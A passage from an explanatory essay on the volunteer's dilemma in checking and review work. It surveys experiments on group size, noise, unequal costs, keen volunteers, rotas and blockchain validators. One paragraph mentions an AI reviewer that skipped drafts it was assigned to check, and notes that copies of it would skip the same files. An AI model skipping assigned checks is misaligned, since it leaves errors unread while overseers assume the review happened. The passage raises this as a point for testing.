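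Under the majority rule, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to read, because one vote cannot stop the decision. The same risk exists in any task that needs at least two volunteers, but not when a single juror can veto the decision.

The advantage of the majority rule in small panels disappears if reviewers often miss errors. In the earlier example, three reviewers read every file and each notice 70% of the errors. If one veto is enough to block a decision, 2.7% of wrong decisions pass, but if two reviewers must agree, 21.6% pass, because often only one of the three notices the error.

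False alarms have the opposite effect. If each of the three people wrongly objects to 5% of correct decisions, a rule that lets any one of them veto a decision stops 14% of correct decisions, while a majority vote stops fewer than 1%.

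## Experiments on group size, from pairs to teams of 300

Diekmann's formula predicts that as a group grows, each person volunteers less often and the chance that nobody volunteers (P0) rises. An experiment can support the first prediction and contradict the second, because P0 depends on how fast the individual rate falls. Suppose each member of a pair volunteers 80% of the time. The equilibrium rate for a group of ten is then 16%, but if each member volunteered more than about 28% of the time, P0 would be lower than in the pair.

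In most of these experiments, volunteering means giving up money. The experimenter can then set c and b exactly and know for certain whether someone volunteered. But paying a fee takes no attention, so these experiments cannot show how carefully a volunteer would check a file.

### Playing for money

Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, used a game that each participant played once, in groups of 2 to 101. Everyone received 100 if at least one person in the group volunteered, and each volunteer paid 50, so c/b was 0.5. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, reprint the results. Six of the eight group sizes appear here beside the equilibrium figures:

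| Group size | Each person volunteers | In equilibrium | Nobody volunteers | In equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 50% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 29% | 7% | 35% |
| 5 | 43% | 16% | 6% | 42% |
| 7 | 25% | 11% | 13% | 45% |
| 21 | 30% | 3% | 0% | 48% |
| 101 | 35% | 0.7% | 0% | 50% |

People in larger groups volunteered less often, although the rate stopped falling once groups reached about seven people. The probability that nobody volunteered should in theory have doubled between the smallest group and the largest, but it fell almost to zero.

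The P0 figures match what the individual rates imply if people choose independently, so they are probably calculations, not counts of real groups. According to Kopányi-Peuker (2018), *Yes, I'll do it*, 203 people answered a questionnaire and Franzen assigned them to groups afterwards. Each group size had about 25 people on average, too few to conclude much from the differences between adjacent rows.

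In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had participants play 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. This gave them a chance to discover that free-riding is advantageous, which people who play only once don't have. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But even with repeated play, the share of groups with no volunteer fell as group size grew, contrary to the prediction that it would rise.

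### How noise reverses the prediction

Goeree and colleagues explained both results with quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them. Someone who would gain slightly by volunteering always volunteers in the ordinary equilibrium, but in a quantal response equilibrium is only slightly more likely to volunteer than to skip, and becomes more likely to volunteer as the gain grows. Each person's gain depends on how often the others volunteer, so everyone's probability of volunteering must still be consistent with everyone else's.

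A common form of the model, called logit, sets each person's odds of volunteering as follows:

(chance of volunteering) / (chance of skipping) = exp(λ × gain)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the gain from volunteering is b × q^(n−1) − c, since volunteering prevents the loss b only when all the others skip. λ measures how closely people follow the payoffs. When λ is zero, each person volunteers with probability one half, and as λ grows, their choices approach the ordinary equilibrium.

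In *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Bland refitted this model to the data from the 20-round experiment. Everyone in that game received 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2, so b was 0.8 and c/b was 0.25. Bland estimated λ at 11.1, almost the same as the original estimate.

In a pair, the fitted model has each person skip 33% of the time. Volunteering therefore gains 0.8 × 0.33 − 0.2, or 0.064. Multiplying by 11.1 gives 0.71, and exp(0.71) is about 2, so people are twice as likely to volunteer as to skip. That is the 67% in the first row below, where the P0 columns follow from the individual rates:

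| Group size | Each volunteers, ordinary equilibrium | Each volunteers, fitted noisy model | P0, ordinary equilibrium | P0, fitted noisy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Noise moves each person's probability of volunteering towards 50%. People in a pair would otherwise volunteer more than half the time, so noise makes them less likely to volunteer. It has no effect in a group of three, and it makes people in larger groups more likely to volunteer. In a group of twelve, an increase from 12% to 20% per person reduces the probability that nobody volunteers (P0) by two-thirds.

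The effect becomes stronger in very large groups. A person who volunteers unnecessarily loses at most c, however many others are present. At the estimated λ, people make a mistake of that size about 10% of the time. The individual rate of volunteering therefore never drops below about 10%, and each new member makes it less likely that everyone skips. Goeree and Holt prove that, with any amount of noise, P0 approaches zero as the group grows.

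How large the group must be depends on the amount of noise. If λ were twice as high in this game, P0 would be 9% in a pair, 14% in a group of six and still 13% in a group of twelve. Doubling all the payoffs would have the same effect, because each mistake would then cost twice as much. Small laboratory payments may therefore make large groups look safer than they would be if each check took an afternoon.

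Goeree and Holt's "noise" includes anything the experimenter cannot see, such as distraction or kindness, so a good fit does not show that people are making errors. According to Bland, participants in the 20-round experiment also differed more than a model with identical people allows. Bland fitted two variants in which people differ in how much they enjoy volunteering or dislike doing it unnecessarily. These variants imply a P0 of about 20% in a pair, almost twice the figure in the table, though P0 is again lower in groups of twelve.

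### When volunteering takes most of the benefit

Franzen's largest groups were mainly hypothetical. Kopányi-Peuker put 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia into groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100, connecting the two laboratories over the internet. Each person decided once whether to volunteer. Everyone in a group with at least one volunteer received €10, and volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others.

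| Group size | Cost | Each person volunteers | In equilibrium | Groups with no volunteer | In equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 31% | 29% | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | €8 | 20% | 11% | 59% | 72% |
| 15 | €5 | 20% | 5% | 0% | 48% |
| 15 | €8 | 11% | 2% | 0% | 79% |
| 39 | €5 | 23% | 2% | 0% | 49% |
| 39 | €8 | 23% | 0.6% | 0% | 80% |
| 103 | €5 | 21% | 0.7% | 0% | 50% |
| 92 | €8 | 18% | 0.2% | 0% | 80% |

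The formula's prediction is almost exactly right for three people at the lower cost, but far off for larger groups. Individual volunteering rates drop somewhat as groups grow from 3 to 15 people, but don't decline consistently beyond that.

The zero failure rates are less certain than they look because there were only six groups of 15 at each cost and one group in each larger condition. At a cost of €8, the 11% volunteering rate implies that about one in six groups of 15 would have no volunteer, though all six had at least one. But in groups of 39 or more, the individual rates leave almost no chance that nobody volunteers.

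The extra volunteers also made people better off. In the symmetric equilibrium, a person expects to earn b − c regardless of group size, which is €5 or €2 here. Participants in groups of 15 earned about €9 on average at either cost, because few people paid and everyone got the benefit. In groups of three, they earned about €5.10 at the lower cost and €2.50 at the higher one.

Volunteers told Kopányi-Peuker that they mostly wanted to make sure they earned something. Those who did not volunteer said they had expected someone else to. People with a background in economics volunteered less than others. They made up about two-thirds of the participants in Amsterdam and fewer than a fifth in Valencia, which accounted for most of the difference in volunteering between the two cities. How far a group departs from the equilibrium seems to depend on who is in it.

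Kopányi-Peuker suggests that with repetition people might learn to volunteer less, or a few might end up volunteering every time. The experiment by Goeree and colleagues, which ran for 20 rounds, is evidence against a complete return to the equilibrium, but only for groups of up to twelve.

### Waiting for somebody else to help

People can free-ride by waiting to see whether somebody else helps first. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, built a game in which one participant, the victim, started with 20 points and lost one every second. Any of the one, two or four bystanders could stop the loss. The first to do so lost 4 points and received nothing in return.

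If bystanders care about the victim, each second is a small volunteer's dilemma. A bystander who waits may avoid the fee, but the victim may lose another point. Campos-Mercade's model predicts that a lone bystander helps at once, while in larger groups each bystander waits longer and the victim gets help later and less often. These predictions do not specify a value of c/b, because b is each bystander's private concern for the victim.

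Eighty people took part in Copenhagen. In the first seven rounds, each bystander chose in advance how long to wait if nobody else stepped in:

| Bystanders | Each helps immediately | Each never helps | Average time until the victim gets help | Victims who never get help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 5.6 seconds | 25% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 4.2 seconds | 7% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 3.2 seconds | 2% |

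The averages count a bystander or group that never helped as taking 20 seconds. The bystanders behaved roughly as predicted, apart from the quarter who refused to help even when alone. With one other bystander present, most people delayed helping rather than not helping at all. This is better evidence for free-riding than a lower rate of helping would be, because someone who merely felt less responsible around others would have no reason to wait and then help.

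Contrary to the prediction, victims were more likely to get help with two bystanders than with one, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference in average time could be due to chance. When bystanders played another seven rounds in real time, 79% of victims got help with one bystander, 88% with two and 92% with four.

By the engineer's calculation, if each bystander refused 25% of the time regardless of company, both members of a pair would refuse about 6% of the time. The actual figure was 7%, so pairs were almost as likely to provide help as if each bystander had decided independently. But immediate help was less likely when others were present, at about 34% in the larger groups compared with 61% for a single bystander. Victims were better off with a group only if they could wait more than about three seconds for help. Similarly, a pair of reviewers may be a poor choice for a decision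 that takes effect within minutes, even if one of them would check it by the end of the day.

Campos-Mercade attributes the victims' better results in larger groups to differences between bystanders, since a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of people who never help. Concern for the victim does not easily explain why some bystanders chose to step in only after 16 to 19 seconds, when they would give up 4 points to save the victim at most 4. Campos-Mercade suggests they wanted to think of themselves as people who would help, but hoped somebody else would do it first.

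### Checking comments for hate speech

Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) ran the experiment closest to a reviewer's job, reported in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*. They posted an ordinary job on Clickworker, an online labour market, without mentioning an experiment. Each worker read 30 forum comments about pictures related to migration, refugees or cultural differences, and rated their sentiment and whether they contained hate speech. The job paid €0.90 and took 14.5 minutes on average.

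Afterwards, the workers learned that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments so that the researchers could check the quality of the ratings. If at least one person volunteered, everyone on the team would receive another €0.90; otherwise, nobody would. Workers decided without knowing what their teammates had done, and the decision did not affect their platform rating.

Hillenbrand and colleagues randomly assigned workers to teams of 3, 30 or 300. They also gave some workers the same offer without the dilemma. One group earned the bonus only by doing the second round themselves, and another could do the second round for no pay. In total, 2,142 workers reached the end. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, give the exact rates by team size:

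| Condition | Workers | Share who volunteered | Implied chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, unpaid | 192 | 27.1% | 73% |
| Alone, paid | 196 | 68.4% | 32% |
| Team of 3 | 588 | 51.4% | 11% |
| Team of 30 | 582 | 55.2% | almost zero |
| Team of 300 | 584 | 52.7% | almost zero |

The last column assumes that workers chose independently. The value for a team of three is 0.486 cubed, or about 0.11. For a team of 30, it is 0.448 to the power 30, or about 3 in 100 billion.

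Even the first prediction fails here, because team size made no detectable difference to how often workers volunteered, although they volunteered less in a team than alone. In an earlier experiment with 2,733 workers on the same platform, volunteering rates were between 52% and 55%.

The workers' effort had no fixed price, so the formula gives no exact prediction, but a c/b of 0.24 would produce the 51% rate in teams of three. With that ratio, the formula implies that only 5% of workers in a team of 30 and 0.5% in a team of 300 would have volunteered, and that P0 would have risen from 11% to more than 20%.

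This is a good result for an employer who needs one volunteer, but it wastes labor. In a team of 300, about 158 people would volunteer. At 14.5 minutes each, they would spend about 38 hours on a job that needed only one of them. Hillenbrand and colleagues therefore recommend smaller teams where managers cannot prevent duplicated work, and see an argument for larger ones where finishing the job is all that matters.

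### Why team size made no difference

At the end, 93% of the workers correctly remembered their team's size, so most had not overlooked it. They also did not see the task as a pleasure, since payment raised the share of lone workers who volunteered from 27% to 68%, and a smaller share volunteered when a teammate could earn the bonus for them.

Noise doesn't fully explain the result either. In Goeree and Holt's model, noise can raise the volunteering rate in a large group towards 50%, but not above it. The rate in teams of 30 was 55%, and with 582 workers, chance would rarely produce a rate that far above 50%. Some workers must have had another reason to volunteer.

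Some of them were willing to rate more comments unpaid. If 27% of any team would do this and everyone else skipped, a team of 30 would almost never lack a volunteer, but a team of three would lack one 39% of the time. People willing to work unpaid therefore matter most in large teams.

To see whether workers' expectations of one another explained the result, Hillenbrand and colleagues asked each worker how likely it was that at least one teammate would volunteer, and paid a bonus for accuracy. The average answer was 61% in teams of three and about 70% in both larger team sizes. The true figure was 76% in teams of three and practically 100% in the larger teams.

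These mistaken beliefs would weaken the effect of team size even on a worker who cared only about money. A worker in a team of 30 who believes there is a 30% chance that nobody else will volunteer expects to gain 27 cents by volunteering. A worker in a team of three who holds the average belief expects to gain 35 cents. With accurate beliefs, workers would have expected to gain 21 cents in a team of three and nothing in a team of 30.

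But within a team, workers who were more confident that somebody else would volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves. Money cannot explain this, since those workers had less financial reason to volunteer. For every 10 percentage points of added confidence, the share of volunteers rose by about 5 points. Hillenbrand and colleagues call this conditional volunteering and suggest that it comes from concern about image. People who think their teammates are doing the work may not want to seem lazy or selfish to the employer or to themselves.

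The causation could also run the other way. Someone who has decided to volunteer may assume that other people are similar and so report a high expectation that they will volunteer too. Half the workers stated their belief before making their decision and half afterwards. The order made little difference, but this does not rule out reverse causation, because a worker can make up their mind before answering either question. Hillenbrand and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary beliefs experimentally and that something else may have influenced both beliefs and decisions.

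The published version adds an experiment, with 338 people in teams of 3 or 30, on whether the purpose of the work matters. When the instructions stressed that researchers would use the ratings, 73% volunteered in the small teams and 64% in the larger ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the instructions made clear that nobody would use the extra ratings, the rates were 72% and 55%, which was a significant difference. Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that people behave more strategically when their work has no purpose beyond the bonus.

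The evidence for that is weak, though it is plausible and would be encouraging for people who review decisions about benefits or medical care. Volunteering fell by 9 percentage points in one condition and by 17 in the other, and with roughly 85 people in each of the four groups, chance could easily produce the 8-point difference. Even where the work was useless, a team of 30 with a 55% volunteering rate would almost never lack a volunteer.

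### One person or two

Most organisations choose between one reviewer and two, but of these experiments, only Campos-Mercade's compared one person with two directly. Adding the second person cut the share of victims who got no help from 25% to 7%.

The Clickworker experiment compared lone workers with teams of three, and the implied failure rate fell from 32% to 11%. A pair would have failed less often than a lone worker if each partner had volunteered more than 44% of the time. If partners had volunteered as often as members of the teams of three, a pair would have failed 24% of the time.

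In both experiments, a lone person often declined. By contrast, in the game that Goeree and colleagues used, a lone player who refused to volunteer would receive 0.2 instead of 0.8, a mistake that the fitted noisy model predicts in only about 0.1% of cases. The same model predicts that pairs fail 11% of the time and groups of twelve 7% of the time. Larger groups fail even less often in this model, but it takes more than 60 people to match the reliability of one. That figure extrapolates far beyond the groups in the experiment, and nobody in the data played alone. Still, the model shows that P0 can fall from pairs to larger groups, as it did in the experiments, even if adding a second person to a lone player raises it, as Diekmann predicted.

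As in the Berlin experiments, the choice therefore depends mostly on how reliable the first reviewer is. If someone working alone skips 25% of files, two independent partners can each skip up to 50% before the pair does worse than the lone reviewer. If someone working alone skips only 1%, that limit falls to 10%. The lone bystanders in Copenhagen were paying to help someone else, and those on Clickworker were deciding whether to do 15 minutes of work for 90 cents. Reviewers who suffer little when a wrong decision harms a claimant may be in a similar position. An agency that finds them skipping files has more to gain from a second reviewer than one whose reviewers already read nearly everything.

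An agency could also add a second copy of a language model instead of a second person, but the two copies may not choose independently. A second copy of Lijo's AI reviewer, for example, would have had the same instructions and so the same reason to skip a draft. If the copies always skip the same files, adding more copies leaves just as many files unread. Tests of language models in this game therefore need to measure how often the copies skip the same file, as well as how often each one skips.

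## Checkers with unequal costs and motives

In Diekmann's 1985 game, a check is equally burdensome for everyone, but real reviewers differ. Someone who has handled disability claims for ten years may need twenty minutes for a file that takes a new recruit two hours. Some people also enjoy the work, or would feel bad about leaving it undone. Because of these differences, a larger group is more likely to include somebody who is happy to do the check.

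### When costs are private

Suppose each reviewer knows their own cost, but knows only how costs are spread among colleagues. Let F(x) be the share of people whose cost is at most x. Each person then checks if their cost is below some cutoff c* and skips otherwise, as in Harsanyi's account of mixed strategies, except that the differences can now be large. A person exactly at the cutoff must lose the same amount either way:

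c* = b × (1 − F(c*))^(n−1)

The right-hand side is the loss from an unread file multiplied by the chance that all n − 1 colleagues have costs above the cutoff. A file goes unread if everybody's cost is above it:

P0 = (1 − F(c*))^n

If costs are spread evenly between 0 and b, F(x) is x/b. In a pair, the cutoff is then half of b, so each person reads half the files and both skip a quarter of them. With ten people the cutoff falls to 0.18b. The first column below gives P0 for this case, and the others change the range of costs:

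| People assigned | Costs from 0 to b | Costs from 0.2b to b | Costs from 0 to 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Limit in a very large group | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the first column, the share of files left unread (P0) rises when a second person is added, then falls slowly as more join. Even a hundred people would leave 3% unread. If everyone instead had the average cost of 0.5b, P0 would rise from 0.25 in a pair to 0.46 in a group of ten.

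As the group grows, P0 approaches the lowest possible cost divided by b. In a huge group, the cutoff has to fall almost to that lowest cost, because at any higher cutoff somebody else would almost certainly check. If even the quickest reader loses 0.2b by checking, as in the second column, adding more people will never bring P0 below 0.2.

In the third column, half of the people have a cost above b and would not read a file even if they were the only checker. In this case, adding a second person helps a little.

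Reviewers do better in larger groups, even when more files go unread. A reviewer whose cost is below the cutoff c* loses that cost, and one whose cost is above it loses c* on average. With costs from 0 to b, a slow reader whose cost is 0.9b loses 0.9b when working alone, 0.5b in a pair and 0.18b in a group of ten. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2025) proves that, in general, adding people never makes any member worse off, whatever their cost, although it can make the group less likely to succeed. It also shows that everyone in a very large group does as well as a lone person with the lowest possible cost. With identical reviewers, by contrast, everyone lost c in a group of any size. These payoffs leave out the claimants, who gain nothing from the time that slow readers save.

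### A few people who want the job

Some people may prefer to do the check even if a colleague would otherwise do it. If a fixed share k of the pool has this preference, the chance that a group of n includes no such person is (1 − k)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. P0 cannot be higher than that, so it shrinks towards zero too.

In small groups, though, keen people may make no difference. Suppose 20% of reviewers are keen and the rest are Diekmann's identical checkers, with c/b at 0.2. In a pair, the equilibrium still requires the average person to skip 20% of files. The ordinary reviewers know that some colleagues are keen, so they skip more, which exactly cancels the keen people's extra effort. P0 remains 0.04 in a pair and 0.134 in a group of five. In groups of nine or more, the ordinary reviewers don't read at all, so they have no more effort to withdraw. P0 is then 0.8^n, which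 is 0.107 with ten people and 0.012 with twenty, and it falls below the pair's 0.04 once the group reaches fifteen.

Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, designed an experiment to measure how many people are keen, with 180 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each round, everyone in a group received $10 except one member, who got nothing unless someone helped. If one of the others gave up $1, that member received $9. In some sessions, helping cost $4 and the member received $6. Groups had between one and seven potential helpers.

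Helpers had 30 seconds to volunteer. They could also choose in advance to volunteer at the first possible instant, or tick a box to volunteer at the last. Only the first volunteer paid, with ties broken at random, and nobody learned during the round whether anyone else had volunteered. The timing therefore revealed people's motives. Someone who wanted to be the one who helped would volunteer at once. Someone who wanted the victim to get help, but preferred someone else to pay, would wait until the end. People who refused when they were the only possible helper did not think the help was worth the price.

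In half of the sessions, the experimenters announced at the end who had paid in the round that counted. Bergstrom and colleagues estimated these shares:

| | $1, anonymous | $1, payer announced | $4, anonymous | $4, payer announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want to be the one who helps | 22% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| Help as a last resort | 38% | 29% | 33% | 23% |
| Refuse | 21% | 17% | 40% | 42% |
| Volunteer in between | 19% | 18% | 12% | 16% |

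(The paper prints 15% instead of 33% for last-resort helpers in the third column, but the column would then add up to only 82%, and the paper's breakdown by group size supports the higher figure.)

The share who volunteered at the first instant did not change detectably with the number of potential helpers, as one would expect of people who want to do the job themselves. It did change with the cost of helping and with whether the payer's identity was announced. Announcing it clearly raised the share when helping cost $1, but the four-point increase at $4 could be chance.

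After each round, the experimenters asked volunteers whether, in a tie, they would rather pay or let the other person pay. At least three-quarters of those who had volunteered at the first instant said they would rather pay, except in the sessions with a $4 price and an announcement, where only about half did. Counting only the first-instant volunteers who said they would rather pay lowers the keen share to between 9% and 30%. The others may have felt that offering at once was right but hoped it would cost them nothing.

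A second helper was useful in this experiment because so many people refused when alone. At $4 without an announcement, 40% of lone helpers refused. With two potential helpers, each refused 51% of the time, so both would refuse 26% of the time. With seven, each refused 55% of the time, so all seven would refuse less than 2% of the time.

That last figure is too optimistic for reviewers. Volunteering late in a group of seven was nearly free because somebody else had probably volunteered earlier and would pay, whereas every reviewer who reads a file spends time on it. In a large group, an agency could count only on the keen people. If they make up 15% of the pool, a group of ten would have none of them 20% of the time.

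The share also depends on what the task demands. Very few people offer a kidney to a stranger, for example, and patients die waiting. Bergstrom and colleagues point to Wikipedia, which in 2015 had about 30,000 active editors in English and 500 million monthly readers. Such a small keen minority is enough for an encyclopaedia that anyone can edit, but it would almost never supply a member to a panel of five.

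### When one person does better than a group

People who refuse to help have the opposite effect to keen people. In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) modelled a population in which a share γ value the result more than the cost of helping, and so would help if alone, while the rest never help. A lone person then fails to help with probability 1 − γ.

In a group, those who are willing to help know that some of the others are not, and help more often to make up for it. As long as they can make up for it completely, P0 is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)), the same as in Diekmann's game. Here c and b are the cost and the benefit for a willing person. One person is therefore more reliable than a group of n when

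γ > 1 − (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If c/b is 0.2, one reviewer does better than a pair only if more than 96% of reviewers would read the file when working alone, and better than a group of ten only if more than 83% would. If c/b is 0.5, the thresholds are 75% for a pair and 54% for a group of ten. Below the threshold, the group does better. If few enough people are willing to read the file, they all read it every time, and the engineer's calculation applies to the group.

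Campos-Mercade tested the idea on 378 people in Hamburg. One, two or three participants could each pay €3, and if at least one did, a recipient got €5. The experimenter recorded who paid when no one else could. The computer then sorted people into pools of six, with either mostly payers or mostly non-payers in each. Everyone learned how many payers their pool had, and the computer formed new groups within each pool.

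People who had paid when alone paid again about 85% of the time if they were the only one who could help, whether their pool had few payers or many. In pairs, 69% of them paid when the pool had few payers and 52% when it had many. In groups of three, the figures were 60% and 40%. The payers seem to have cared equally about the recipient in both pools, so the difference must come from what they expected the others to do. This is some of the clearest evidence for free-riding in any of these experiments.

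It also conflicts with Hillenbrand and colleagues' finding that workers who expected more volunteering from teammates volunteered more. Campos-Mercade's evidence is stronger on this point because he varied what people knew about one another, but concern about looking lazy may matter more to people working for an employer.

In the last stage, participants said what they would do for each possible number of payers in the pool. When all six were payers, a lone person was 18 percentage points more likely to help than a pair. When only one was a payer, a lone person was 19 points less likely to help than a pair. They were equally likely to help when about five of the six were payers.

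Campos-Mercade compared this with 80 earlier bystander studies. In 32 of them one person was more likely to help than a group, and in the other 48 the group was more likely to help. A line fitted to the data puts the turning point where about 80% of people help when alone. This matches the 83% less closely than it seems to, because by the last stage of the Hamburg experiment those labelled as payers paid only 69% of the time when alone. At five payers in six, a lone person therefore helped about 60% of the time. Campos-Mercade also acknowledges a statistical problem. A study that happens by chance to find many lone helpers will also tend to find that one person is more likely to help than a group, even if the two are unrelated. The direction of the rule is well supported, but an agency shouldn't treat 80% as a known threshold.

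For an agency, the uncomfortable implication is that telling its best reviewers how conscientious their colleagues are could make them read less.

### When people know who has the easier job

So far we have assumed that nobody can see anyone else's cost. If everybody can, the mixed equilibrium oddly predicts that people with higher costs are more likely to volunteer. In Diekmann's 1993 example, three bystanders see somebody drowning and only one of them can swim well, yet the poor swimmers are more likely to jump in.

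This is because each person's probability of reading has to leave the others indifferent between reading and skipping. Suppose a file takes Amara one hour and Ben three, and each loses the equivalent of four hours if neither reads it. Amara is indifferent only if Ben skips a quarter of the files, and Ben only if Amara skips three-quarters. So Ben reads three times as often as Amara, even though he takes three times as long. There is also an equilibrium in which Amara reads every file and Ben reads none. A visible difference in speed gives them a way to settle on it, as age does for Osborne's witnesses.

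Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer’s Dilemma*, ran this game with 144 students, in pairs or groups of six. Everyone received $1 if somebody volunteered and $0.20 if nobody did. In each of 24 rounds, volunteering cost each person either $0.20 or $0.60, which gives the same ratios as Amara and Ben's. (The instructions printed with a later version of the paper put the payoff without a volunteer at zero, but the prediction is backwards in either case.) When participants could see the costs in their group, they volunteered at these rates:

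| Group | Low-cost members | High-cost members | Implied chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two low-cost | 51% | | 24% |
| Two high-cost | | 37% | 40% |
| One of each | 92% | 16% | 7% |
| Six low-cost | 26% | | 17% |
| Six high-cost | | 21% | 25% |
| Three of each | 53% | 7% | 8% |

People with lower costs tended to volunteer, as they had in Diekmann's own experiment. More surprisingly, a pair with one low-cost and one high-cost member was much more reliable than a pair with two low-cost members, because the two low-cost people could not tell which of them should volunteer. An agency that pairs a specialist with a generalist may therefore have fewer unread files than one that pairs two specialists, provided that both people know which of them is the specialist. In a mixed group of six, the low-cost members volunteered much less often, because there were three of them and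 they again had to guess who would do it.

Other participants knew only their own cost. For pairs, the private-cost model with two possible costs predicts that low-cost people always volunteer and high-cost people never do, so a quarter of pairs fail. Healy and Pate's averages imply that about 78% of low-cost people and 36% of high-cost people volunteered, and that about 18% of pairs failed. Among pairs who could see both costs, about 19% failed. Seeing both costs helped unequal pairs, but equal pairs failed often enough to cancel the benefit.

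The students changed partners every round. Two people who play together repeatedly can take turns volunteering, and *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* reports that pairs with equal costs mostly did. When costs were unequal, the player with the lower cost volunteered more often.

### Dividing the work

Colleagues can also reduce one another's costs by sharing the work, as when three people clean a community hall faster than one could. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which the volunteers split a fixed cost equally. An agency could share the cost of checking a long file by dividing it into sections, or it could ask who is willing and then draw one of them to read all of it. The two methods are equivalent for people who care only about their average costs.

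Sharing reduces the work each volunteer has to do whenever somebody else volunteers too, so people volunteer more often. With c/b at 0.2, it lowers P0 from 0.04 to 0.012 in a pair and from 0.167 to 0.057 in a group of ten. P0 still rises with group size, towards a limit of about 0.07 instead of the 0.2 it approaches without sharing. Each volunteer's share is small if many people volunteer, but a lone volunteer has to do all the work, and the equilibrium number of volunteers stays low enough to make that a real risk.

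Weesie and Franzen tested the effect of cost sharing with a questionnaire that 465 students in Bern answered correctly. The benefit was 100 points, volunteering cost 40 or 80, and groups had two, four or eight members. Sharing raised volunteering in pairs with the higher cost, from 21% when each volunteer bore the full cost to 53% when volunteers shared it. The predicted harm from larger groups did not appear. With a shared cost of 80, the individual rates imply that 22% of pairs and 6% of groups of eight would have no volunteer, whereas the theory predicts 45% and 61%. With a shared cost of 40, group size made almost no difference, and the implied rates were 12% for pairs and 14% for groups of eight.

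### Volunteers or conscripts

An agency can let a group decide who reads a file, or it can use a rota that names one person. Suppose ten reviewers have reading times spread evenly between zero and ten hours per file. Each knows only their own time, and each loses ten hours if nobody reads the file. A rota picks people regardless of speed, so the reader needs five hours on average, and every file gets read. If the ten decide for themselves, only those who need less than about 1.8 hours will read. Together they spend 1.5 hours per file, but 14% of files go unread, so the group loses another 14 hours per file on average. The rota is better for the group as a whole. Naming the quickest reviewer each time would be better still, at less than an hour per file on average, if the agency could find out who that was.

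This comparison assumes that a conscript would rather read the file than let a bad decision through. In Santa Barbara, between 17% and 42% of people refused to help even when nobody else could. If a rota names such a person, the file goes unread, and their colleagues don't know that they should step in. But naming people who help only as a last resort gets them to help, because it makes them the last resort. A rota works best if it includes them along with the keen people and leaves out those who refuse.

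There is a little evidence that asking people to sign up might separate these groups. Participants in Santa Barbara who had joined a bone marrow registry were 14 percentage points more likely than others to volunteer immediately, though only 23 people had joined and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Blood donors were no more likely to volunteer immediately, but were 10 points more likely to do so at the last moment. So a person who has signed up for one unpaid job may be keen, or may have thought that nobody else would do it.

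Reviewers who volunteer are not necessarily careful. A file may seem easy to check because the reviewer is an expert, or because the reviewer skims. If volunteers notice 40% of errors and reviewers who check only when required would notice 70%, an error is twice as likely to remain after one volunteer reads the file as after one of the other reviewers does (60% versus 30%).

Relying on volunteers also tends to give the work to the same people. Bergstrom and colleagues describe an experiment by Lise Vesterlund and others in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to accept a smaller payment than the other two so that all three could earn more. Women volunteered in 34% of the rounds they played, and men in 21%. Bergstrom and colleagues found a similar gap in their own data when helping cost $1, but no significant gap when it cost $4.

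## Validators who check claims on a blockchain

On some blockchains, validators check claims made by someone who can choose to cheat, and who will consider how likely the validators are to check. This differs from the earlier cases, where an AI that misreads a medical file, for example, will misread it whether or not anyone is likely to check.

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Having all of them repeat every calculation is slow and expensive, so an "optimistic rollup" does the calculations elsewhere. One party, the asserter, puts down a deposit and posts the result to the main blockchain. Other parties, called validators, usually have a week to repeat the calculation and challenge the result. One correct challenge stops a false claim and costs the asserter its deposit. If nobody challenges a false claim, the asserter may be able to take all the money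 users keep in the rollup.

One honest check is therefore enough. Conway, So and colleagues (2024) calculate in *opML* that if each of ten validators has a 50% chance of being dishonest, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. Like the engineer's calculation, this assumes that honest validators do the checking. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Node, Two Roles* that validators typically earn nothing for checking as long as every claim is correct. The two largest optimistic rollups, Base and Arbitrum, let anyone become a validator, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to check claims.

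Blockchain researchers call this problem the "verifier's dilemma". *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes an earlier form among "miners", who race to add the next batch of transactions to a blockchain and are supposed to check one another's batches for free. A miner who checks carefully falls behind, but one who skips the check may build on an invalid batch and earn nothing. Unlike the volunteer's dilemma, the verifier's dilemma can affect someone working alone, because checking is wasted effort if nobody cheats, but cheating becomes profitable once the checking stops.

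### How often the asserter cheats

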